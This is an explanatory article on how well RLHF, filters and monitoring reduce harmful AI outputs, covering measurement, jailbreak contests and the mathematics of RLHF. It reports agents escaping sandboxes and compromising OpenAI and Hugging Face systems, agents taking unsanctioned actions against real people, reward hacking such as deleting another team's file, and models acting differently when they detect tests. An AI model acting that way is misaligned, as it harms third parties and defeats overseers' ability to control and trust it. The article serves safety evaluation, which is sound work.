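# The effectiveness of RLHF, filters and monitoring in reducing harmful AI outputs

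## The safeguards and what each is meant to do

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue the text it receives. The model also learns things its developer does not want it to pass on, such as how to defraud people, break into computers or, in the worst case, make a weapon. Developers can try to keep such knowledge out by removing it from the training data, but some of the biology needed to develop a vaccine also helps with making a pathogen. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that removing all such material "would severely degrade model usefulness" in science, medicine and security. Developers therefore leave much of the knowledge in and use safeguards to keep it from people who might misuse it.

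A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or limit harmful output. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. They also add filters, which block requests or answers in real time and are either separate classifiers or probes that read the model's internal activity. Developers then monitor the model, which means reviewing its use after release to find misuse or bad behaviour and act on it. Defence in depth is the strategy of using several safeguards together, called layers, so that one can catch what another misses.

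### One request, five places to stop it

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot to write an email that poses as a bank and talks customers into giving up their passwords.

An input filter checks the request first. In the simplest version, a second language model is given the request, asked whether it is harmful, and answers yes or no. The Frontier Model Forum also describes specially trained classifiers and linear probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) and add very little delay. If the filter blocks the request, the model writes no email at all, but the filter has to decide on the least evidence because it sees only the request. A bank's security trainer who wants a sample for a staff course might type the same sentence as a fraudster, and the filter would block both or neither, depending on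 how strict it is. A blocked fraudster also learns that this wording fails and can try another.

If the request gets through, the model may decline or answer a safer question, such as how to recognise this kind of email. This behaviour, called trained refusal, needs no separate system while the chatbot runs and can draw on the whole conversation. However, the Frontier Model Forum says that current safety training changes surface behaviour but does not remove the underlying capability, so a model that refuses a plain request may still comply with a disguised one.

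An output filter can act only after the model has started to comply, but it has better evidence than an input filter because it can check the answer itself. A classifier trained for the purpose can check an answer while the model is still producing it and cut it off. By then the user may already have the first few lines, unless the service holds the answer back until the check is complete.

Once the user has the email, nobody can take it back, but the log of the conversation remains. Automated systems flag some conversations for later review, and in some services people read them. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, authorised employees assess cases where the automated classifier is not confident or the context is complicated. People are better at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow and in short supply, and users may not want a stranger reading their conversations. A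 bad purpose sometimes shows only across several messages or accounts, and a reviewer with the logs can spot it where a filter on single messages cannot. This review comes too late to protect the first person who received the email, but it may protect later recipients.

As a last step, the developer can end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. These actions limit what the user can do next but don't recover anything the user already has. They also do little if the user can open a new account in a minute, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests identity checks for anyone who gets a version of a model with looser safeguards.

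All five steps depend on the model running on the developer's own computers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the person running it can leave the filters out, and the developer has no log to review and no account to close. Only the effects of training remain in the downloaded model, and these can be removed too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to do harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

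### Three kinds of harm

The five steps best fit cases like the bank email, but harmful output includes any answer that helps bring about harm to the user or someone else, and any action by a tool-using model that does the same. Three kinds of harmful output differ so much that a safeguard can work well on one and have almost no effect on another.

The first kind of harm is help for a malicious user. Documents differ on what this covers. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* counts phishing, scams, propaganda and surveillance as misuse, while the Frontier Model Forum includes only weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks in that category. A developer's claim about "misuse safeguards" may therefore not cover phishing emails. In all these cases, the user intends harm. The request often reveals that intent, so the model can refuse it or a filter can block it, and closing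 the account removes someone who would otherwise carry on. Such a user is difficult to stop, however, because they will keep trying.

Harm to a vulnerable user is nearly the opposite case, because nobody involved wants any harm. The user may be a child, or an adult in a mental-health crisis. The subject may be dieting, a medicine, or loneliness, and the answer that does damage might be good for most people who ask. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects will often find none. Refusal can be the wrong response, since a person who mentions suicide and gets only a refusal has lost a chance of help. The model has to infer who it is probably talking to and respond well, sometimes over weeks of conversation, and closing the account protects no one. Developers build separate measures for such users. OpenAI's *Safety* news page, for example, lists a community safety report and new protections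 for teenagers, dated October 30, 2026.

The third kind is harmful action that nobody asked for, taken by an agent, which is a model that browses, runs code or sends messages on someone's behalf. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced some safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

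An input filter would have been little use here, because the people giving the instructions were OpenAI's own staff running a legitimate test. Refusal training in its usual form does not obviously help either, because learning to decline bad requests does not teach a model to stay within the limits of a good one. The safeguards that do apply to agents are limits on what they can access (a sandbox, or closed environment with restricted files and network access), a requirement that a person approve risky steps, and monitors that watch actions and can halt them. The Frontier Model Forum presents sandboxes and permissions as a way of keeping damage small even if other safeguards fail, but in July the sandbox itself failed. The UN's scientific panel on AI examined the episode and found lapses in basic cybersecurity practice, as reported in The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is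 ‘unravelling’* (2026), so some of the blame lies with how OpenAI built and ran its sandbox, and less with the idea of one. More generally, Bengio and colleagues point out that human oversight has trouble keeping up with agents, which act fast and in complicated surroundings.

Official documents usually categorize harms a little differently. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into misuse and malfunction, and OpenAI divides them into misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society. Neither scheme has a separate category for harm to vulnerable users, which makes this harm easy to leave out when assessing how well the safeguards work.

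### What developers claim for the layers

OpenAI borrows the idea of layered defences from aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company layers its safeguards "such that all of them would need to fail" before an incident occurs. Read literally, this is too strong, because it can hold only for layers capable of catching the harm in question. In July, an input filter and the threat of a closed account were not really relevant. A system with five safeguards may have five layers against a fraudster but only two against its own agent. The document also makes a weaker, more defensible claim, that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps and that stacking them makes it less likely that something will get past them all. On hacking, OpenAI's *strengthening cyber resilience* goes further and says that no system can guarantee that it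 will prevent all misuse without badly hurting the defenders who need the same abilities.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically use several measures as complementary layers and do not rely on any single one. It adds that this gives them flexibility: a model with stronger behavioural training might need fewer restrictions on access. That is a bolder claim than it looks. Trading one layer against another makes sense only if both cover the same harms and if someone can tell how strong each is, and the same report says that the field lacks reliable methods for assessing how well alignment training works. (Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Trained refusal is one part of it.)

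The most recent statement is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face incident had led the company to tighten its rules. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account, describes OpenAI's four layers: alignment, security and isolation, blocking safeguards, and monitoring with response. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can intervene.

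OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages. While a model is still in research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once the public has access, it relies more on alignment, classifiers and after-the-fact investigation, in which AI agents and human reviewers look across accounts for cyberattacks, biological misuse, illicit copying of the model and misbehaviour by the model itself. It also offers its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities only to users who have passed a review. OpenAI does not present any of these safeguards as infallible. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and that it did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to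 breach.

The outcomes in "prevent, make smaller, or flag" differ greatly in value, and an incident on September 20 ended in one of the less valuable ones. An agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person started looking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours later. One layer failed and another caught the failure, as promised in the document, but the questions had already gone out. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

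Comparing such claims is harder than it should be, because each document cuts up the safeguards in its own way.

| Safeguard | Frontier Model Forum | Bengio and colleagues | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing dangerous training data | Capability limitation | Training | Not among the four layers |
| Trained refusal | Behavioural alignment | Training | Alignment |
| Filters | Detection and intervention | Deployment | Blocking safeguards |
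| Monitoring of use | Detection and intervention | Mostly deployment | Monitoring and response |
| Sandboxes and permissions | Access control | Deployment | Security and isolation |
| Vetting of users | Access control | No layer of its own | Extra protection at release |
| Defences in wider society | Supporting ecosystem | Societal resilience | Not among the four layers |

The *Second Key Update* calls its third layer post-deployment monitoring, but that layer is mostly about watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-made content. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, also counts evaluation before release as a safeguard. An evaluation doesn't block anything by itself, but it informs the decision whether to release a model and with what protections.

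### How much the layers protect

The *Second Key Update* to the International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an outside assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gives technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues agree with the developers that combining safeguards in training, in deployment and after release strengthens protection against both misuse and malfunction. But they write that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that experts disagree about whether those measures are sufficient.

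The reasons given in the November 2025 update are mostly about evidence. Models change so quickly that it is difficult to test safeguards under realistic conditions, and the field has few shared measures of how safeguards perform in real use. The update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, which found that few systematically check whether their documented controls match real-world outcomes. Models have changed a great deal since the update, but the evidence problem remains. OpenAI now says that it monitors all internal use involving tools, and that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Those figures describe a safeguard's coverage and speed, but not how much harm it prevents.

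Bengio and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model, from the study of accidents, to explain why layering safeguards should help. James Reason proposed the model in 1990, according to *Patient safety in dentistry*, and it is now common in hospital safety. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, with holes where it is weak. A hazard that passes through a hole in one slice will normally be stopped by the next. Because harm follows only when the holes in every slice line up, several weak barriers can together provide good protection.

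The argument depends heavily on the word "happen". *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's model as opening and closing at random, with the emphasis on randomness rather than deliberate action. That is a fair description of slips on a hospital ward, but it fits less well when someone attacks a chatbot, trying again after each block and keeping whatever worked. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that even several layers can be vulnerable to attacks designed to break each one.

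Safeguards can also fail together with no attacker involved. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that the classifier guarding a model may be another instance of the same model. If the model misreads a harmful request as innocent, its copy may well do the same. This is correlated failure, in which safeguards miss the same cases more often than chance would predict.

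## How harmful outputs are counted

A developer can find out whether a classifier and the model it guards miss the same requests only by counting what each one misses. Every other claim about safeguards also depends on counts, which are easy to misread. A figure of 1% could mean that a safeguard misses only 1% of harmful requests, or that only 1% of the requests it flags are harmful.

| Measure | What a developer learns from it | Share of what |
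| --- | --- | --- |
| Break rate (or attack success rate) | How often a deliberate attempt gets a harmful answer | Adversarial attempts |
| Miss rate | How much harmful material a safeguard lets through | Harmful cases |
| False positive rate | How often a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags something harmless | Harmless cases |
| Over-refusal rate | How often the model itself declines a harmless request | Harmless requests |
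| Precision | How often a flag is right | Flagged cases |
| Prevalence | How common harmful requests or answers are in real use | Real conversations |

Break rate and miss rate are easy to confuse. A break rate comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output, and it usually measures how often they get past all of a system's safeguards combined. A miss rate measures how often a single safeguard fails to catch harmful cases, which may include plain, undisguised requests. If a filter has a 10% miss rate, the system's break rate can be well below 10% because the model may refuse what the filter lets through, or much higher if attackers have learned what the filter overlooks.

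A filter's false positive and a model's over-refusal look the same to a user, who asks a reasonable question and gets no answer. But a developer can loosen a filter by changing a setting, while fixing over-refusal usually takes more training.

That setting is a threshold. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above the threshold. Lowering it blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or low-risk requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and it made the margin larger for its model Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A developer can reach almost any miss rate by accepting enough false positives, so a miss rate means very little without the false positive rate.

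The same trade-off affects rankings of models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launches a safety index, points out that a model that refused everything would come top if only refusals counted. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The weight is a judgement about how many frustrated users one refusal of a harmful request is worth. Someone running a chatbot for a school might reasonably choose a different weight from someone running one for chemists.

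None of these measures counts the harm that outputs cause in the world. Many answers counted as harmful lead to no actual harm. To learn how much harm a safeguard prevents, researchers would have to compare similar users with and without it.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

In a small test, human experts can judge each answer against a written rubric. In a large one, developers use a model judge, which is a language model that receives the request, the answer and the rubric, and returns a verdict. Model judges are cheap, but the way an answer is phrased can mislead them. They may count a reply as harmful because it agrees warmly, even if its instructions are useless, or as a refusal because it opens with a warning, even if it then complies. People make mistakes too, especially outside their own field, and a grader who knows no chemistry can't tell whether a chemical procedure would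 work.

How much such mistakes matter depends on how common real breaks are. Let p be the true break rate, m the share of harmful answers that the judge overlooks, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. Then:

measured break rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If a judge misses 10% of harmful answers (m) and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones (f), a model that gives harmful answers 50% of the time will have a measured rate of 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, because about two thirds of the flagged answers are safe. A model with a true rate of 0.3% would have a measured rate of 2.3%. A judge that is accurate enough for models that often give harmful answers can therefore be too inaccurate for models that rarely do, and it makes those models look more alike than they are.

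Testers can correct some of the judge's errors with little work by rereading every answer it marks as harmful. In 1,000 answers from the model that breaks 1% of the time, the judge marks only about 29. The harmful answers it missed are harder to find because they are among the 970 or so that it passed.

Anthropic advises evaluators to compare their judges' labels with those of human experts and publish how closely they agree, and to read a sample of transcripts by hand. It also advises them to consider scoring with a different model from the ones under test, so that the judge is less likely to fail in the same ways they do.

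Even experts will disagree about the right verdict on some questions. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale AI built with input from US government experts. It covers cases in which the same answer could support legitimate research or harmful activity. The verdict depends on how much bad intent the model should have inferred and how much lost research one is willing to accept, so a grader can't settle these cases by checking whether the answer is correct and detailed. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem for now by restricting its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, which leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy. Its scores are therefore less open to dispute but cover fewer kinds of harm.

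Harm to vulnerable users raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks for the right dose of a drug. Anthropic advises evaluators to involve clinicians and other specialists, particularly for answers on the border between pass and fail. These tests often need a whole conversation, so a second model may play the user. Anthropic warns that simulated users are imperfect and that evaluators should check them against real patterns of use.

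The result also depends on which questions are asked. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) assembled unambiguously harmful questions, such as how to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They found it harder to get harmful answers to these than to the questions in older sets. One plausible reason is that older sets contain many borderline requests, where answering may not be a serious failure. A developer could therefore lower its break rate just by switching to more clearly harmful questions. Anthropic writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

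### Gray Swan's tracker

The AI security company Gray Swan now publishes such results for many models side by side in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online on December 1, 2026, has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 model releases. The company's researchers write the test items, keep them private so that they stay out of training data, and run new releases on them. The attacks come from public contests where people try to break models without knowing which one they are facing. Gray Swan has held 19 of these contests since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. The version that opened in October, which focuses on agents, has $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

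Two of the benchmarks cover help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan has run them on 54 models using jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Each attack uses one or several messages. The published figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Another benchmark measures a kind of harm that nobody requested: reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

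| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The gap between Google's model and OpenAI's two is wide on every measure, but the gap between Astra and Sol on biological misuse is small enough that a different batch of attacks might reverse it. The cheating rates come from only 25 scenarios, each run five times. The repeat runs show how consistently an agent behaves in a scenario, but they don't add new scenarios. Astra's 0.8% is therefore good evidence about those tasks but weaker evidence about agents at work in general.

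A bigger difficulty is that the tracker's front page doesn't show which layers of safeguards were active for each model. Gray Swan describes the two weapons benchmarks as tests of how well safeguards hold, which suggests that the models were tested as customers get them, with filters on. But a company may use different filters in its chat app and its API. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% could be the rate for trained refusal alone or for refusal and filters together. If it covers both, refusal alone would do worse. Readers therefore can't tell from the table which company has the best refusal training.

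Artificial Analysis states that it tests closed models through the developer's own service and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. This fairly reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but it also means the index compares whole systems with models alone.

Some testers weaken the safeguards on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wants to know what models are able to do, so it tests them with some filters off and with access to the open internet. In July 2026, in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. That is 8%, which is alarming, but nobody should quote it as the rate for a product with its safeguards in place. OpenAI recommends that evaluators match the harness to the claim they want to support and report which one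 they used. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and retries failed steps.)

### What repeated attempts do to a break rate

A break rate per attempt covers only a single try, and attackers usually make more than one. In Gray Swan's most recent contest, held from November 16 to 27, 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts, counting each message as one, and 157,308 of them (2.8%) succeeded.

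If an attacker's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if a safeguard stops 97.2% of attempts, an attacker who tries 25 times has a 1 − 0.972^25, or about 51%, chance of succeeding at least once.

The contest's per-attempt rates ran from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. The same formula gives:

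| Break rate per attempt | After 25 independent attempts | After 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 7% | 26% |
| 2.8% | 51% | 94% |
| 11.4% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so it is useful to check the formula against the contest's results. Of 4,508 participants, only 1,179, about 26%, got at least one break. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically anyone who sent that many would have succeeded, and a 26% success rate would correspond to about 11 messages each. Most people may have sent a handful of messages and given up while a few sent tens of thousands, or a few people may be skilled while the rest could have gone on all month without a break. Gray Swan's totals are consistent with either explanation, and probably both are partly true.

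When skill varies like this, the formula overstates both the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets through and the value of resending a failed request. But it understates the danger from someone who learns from each refusal, because their attempts improve. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, also argues that a person whom one model refuses will probably try several others. The 51% is best read as a warning about how fast small rates add up. Some testers instead record how long an expert needs to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that this took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms on one model.

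### What a clean result allows

If a developer runs 1,000 tests and gets no harmful answers, the model's true failure rate may still be above zero. A model with a true failure rate of p passes all 1,000 tests with probability (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p ≈ 0.003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tests when none of them produces a harmful answer.

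GPT-6.1 Terra's break rate in the contest also happened to be 0.3%. A model with that rate would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 1,000 independent attempts without a failure, and its developer might then report a perfect score. On a service that receives ten million harmful requests, the same rate would mean 30,000 harmful answers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, and it's hard to write that many usefully different questions about harms such as biological weapons.

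The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive, which they almost never are. If the developer wrote all 1,000 questions in English, the 0.3% figure does not cover requests in other languages, and adding more English questions would not change that.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Monitoring runs into a different problem, because most people who use a chatbot are doing nothing wrong. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and a detector catches 80% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations:

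- 100 are harmful. The detector flags 80 of them and misses 20.
- 999,900 are harmless. The detector flags 1% of them, or 9,999.

In this example, 80 of the 10,079 flagged conversations would be harmful, a precision of 0.8%. A reviewer would read about 125 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

The detector is useful because a flagged conversation is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, and people could feasibly review the ten thousand flagged conversations but not all million. But a system that closed accounts automatically on every flag would punish mostly innocent people. Catching more of the harmful conversations would barely improve precision, since even a detector that caught all 100 would be right in only 1% of its flags. Reducing false positives helps much more. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision rises to about 7%, and at 0.01% to about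 44%.

A detector's precision depends on how common harmful conversations are, which a developer has to estimate using the same imperfect detectors. If harmful conversations are ten times as common as assumed, precision can be roughly ten times as high with the same detector.

### An image classifier, offline and live

Companies that scan uploaded images for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have worked with this arithmetic for years, mostly without published error rates. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have depended on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images. Tech Policy Press warns that teams without error rates set thresholds incorrectly and waste reviewers' time, and that some lose confidence in the tool and abandon it.

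On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a new classifier for such images, including AI-generated ones, with a model card that describes how the classifier works and how it performed in tests. The card covers offline and online evaluation separately and has a section on interpreting precision in the online results.

In an offline evaluation, a developer runs the classifier on stored images whose correct labels are known. The developer can then easily calculate the miss rate, the false positive rate and precision, but precision depends on how many abusive images the developer included. The detector from the previous example had a precision of 0.8% on live traffic, where 1 case in 10,000 is harmful. The same detector would have a precision of almost 99% on a collection in which half the cases are harmful.

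In an online evaluation, which uses images from real users, reviewers can measure precision directly by checking the flagged images, but the misses go uncounted because nobody checks the enormous number of images that the classifier passed. A developer can partly get around this by comparing the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If it finds the same number with 52% as many flags, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which matches OpenAI's statement that precision about doubled.

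This spares reviewers nearly half of the images they would have had to check, which is a large gain. But the result is relative. A doubling could take precision from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, and flags would need to be handled quite differently in each case. The new classifier also finds as many images as the old one, but that is no evidence about the images both miss.

Comparing percentages from companies that tried the classifier early can be misleading, because they measure different things. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That is a precision, but only for the flags the classifier was surest of. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that share also depends on the company's rules for banning people, since a correct flag need not end in a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected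 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which gives a miss rate of 10% for that type of image but doesn't measure precision. A platform deciding whether to adopt the classifier would want both precision and miss rate, measured on traffic like its own.

### When the model recognises the test

The discussion so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Unlike an image classifier, a large language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and models sometimes state it in their reasoning before they answer.

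Tests can greatly undercount harmful outputs when a model recognises that it is being tested. For example, a model might give a harmful answer 5% of the time when it takes a request to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of the test questions, testers will measure a rate of 1%, while the rate for users will be closer to 5%. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the testers more certain of the 1% figure without correcting it.

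Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting a model's own remarks about being tested. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, made about 30% more such remarks than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to more frequent refusals and changes in their phrasing, and less to any large change in how the model reasoned about being tested. Clear cases appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios. That is mildly reassuring, but testers look for the worst behaviour in those scenarios, so a distortion there matters more than its frequency suggests. The 30% is also a relative increase, which doesn't show how common the remarks were, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

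Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without writing that it does. The absence of remarks is therefore weak evidence that a result is sound. Nor do remarks prove that a result is false, because a model may suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway.

The simplest countermeasure is to train only on examples in which the model does not remark that it is being tested, and it has not worked well. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an attempt to do this while training a model not to scheme, that is, not to covertly pursue its own aims. The researchers removed every example that showed evaluation awareness at an early selection stage, but awareness still rose over a very short training run. The speaker concludes that developers should expect the same whenever they train modern models with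 reinforcement learning. One experiment and one company's model cards are thin support for such a general claim, but the result is evidence against the idea that models merely copy these remarks from their training examples.

Researchers can also look inside the model for a pattern of activations associated with the thought of being tested, suppress it, and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that the ordinary tests had somewhat understated its misbehavior.

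Others try to make tests that a model can't tell from real use. Ivanov, who developed a set of alignment tests called LURE, reports that they are indistinguishable from records of real use. He would accept a model that always suspects it is being tested, even when talking to real users, because it would behave the same way in both settings.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons outsiders learn too little from testing only the finished model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Evaluators inside the company could also examine how a model behaves in routine work, when it has less reason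 to suspect a test.

The most direct way to make a test look real is to build it from real conversations. A developer takes past conversations, removes personal details, cuts each one off before the old model's last answer, and has the new model write its own. The user's messages can't reveal that this is a test, because nobody wrote them as one. However, this method measures rare harms poorly. At the prevalence assumed earlier, a million conversations would contain 100 harmful ones, and even if the new model handled all 100 well, its failure rate on such conversations could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. Old conversations also contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model. An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat, because the developer has to recreate the websites, files and tools that the agent used, and a flaw in that copy may be enough for the model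 to notice that it is being tested.

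## How training on human feedback reduces harmful answers

A language model starts out with no tendency to refuse harmful requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that learning to continue text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In one of their examples, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced a list of other story assignments. That mistake is harmless, but such a model would probably also continue a fraudulent bank email if given the first lines. RLHF gives the model a second goal, and whether this makes the model safer depends on which answers the training rewards.

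### From example answers to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. A developer who wants the model to refuse harmful requests can include refusals among the examples, such as a polite "no" to a request for a phishing email. The drawback is that somebody has to write every answer, and the model gets no feedback on which of its own answers are bad.

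The second step collects comparisons, which are quicker to make. The model writes several answers to one prompt and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to produce a single number, r, for each answer. The usual assumption is that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

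P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 4 means 98%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher. The loss is therefore largest when the model scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

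In the third step, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read them. Without some restraint, the model could drift towards any odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the training also penalises it for moving away from the model it started as:

maximise: average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

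Here π₀ is the starting model (the one from the first step), π is the model in training, and y is an answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers from the model in training. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the model in training gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes that divergence.

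Training on human feedback takes much less computing than the original training. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning step took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

### Why harmful answers become rare but stay possible

The best possible solution to this problem has an exact form. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

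Now define a new model, π*, by multiplying each of the starting model's probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by a constant Z so that they add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the first expression and rearranging gives

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the ideal trained model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from this result.

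Ideal training reweights the answers the starting model could already give. A low reward makes an answer rarer, but its probability stays above zero because exp(r/β) is always positive.

For example, suppose the starting model answers a request harmfully 20% of the time, and every harmless answer scores higher than every harmful one by the same gap. Training then multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(−gap/β). With a gap of 4 and β = 1, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.018, or 0.0046, a harmful rate of about 0.5%. With a gap of 2 and the same β, the rate is about 3.3%.

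| Reward gap (β = 1) | How often people prefer the harmless answer | Harmful rate, if it started at 20% | Harmful rate, if it started at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 98% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 3.3% | 35% |
| 1 | 73% | 8.4% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| −1 | 27% | 40% | 92% |

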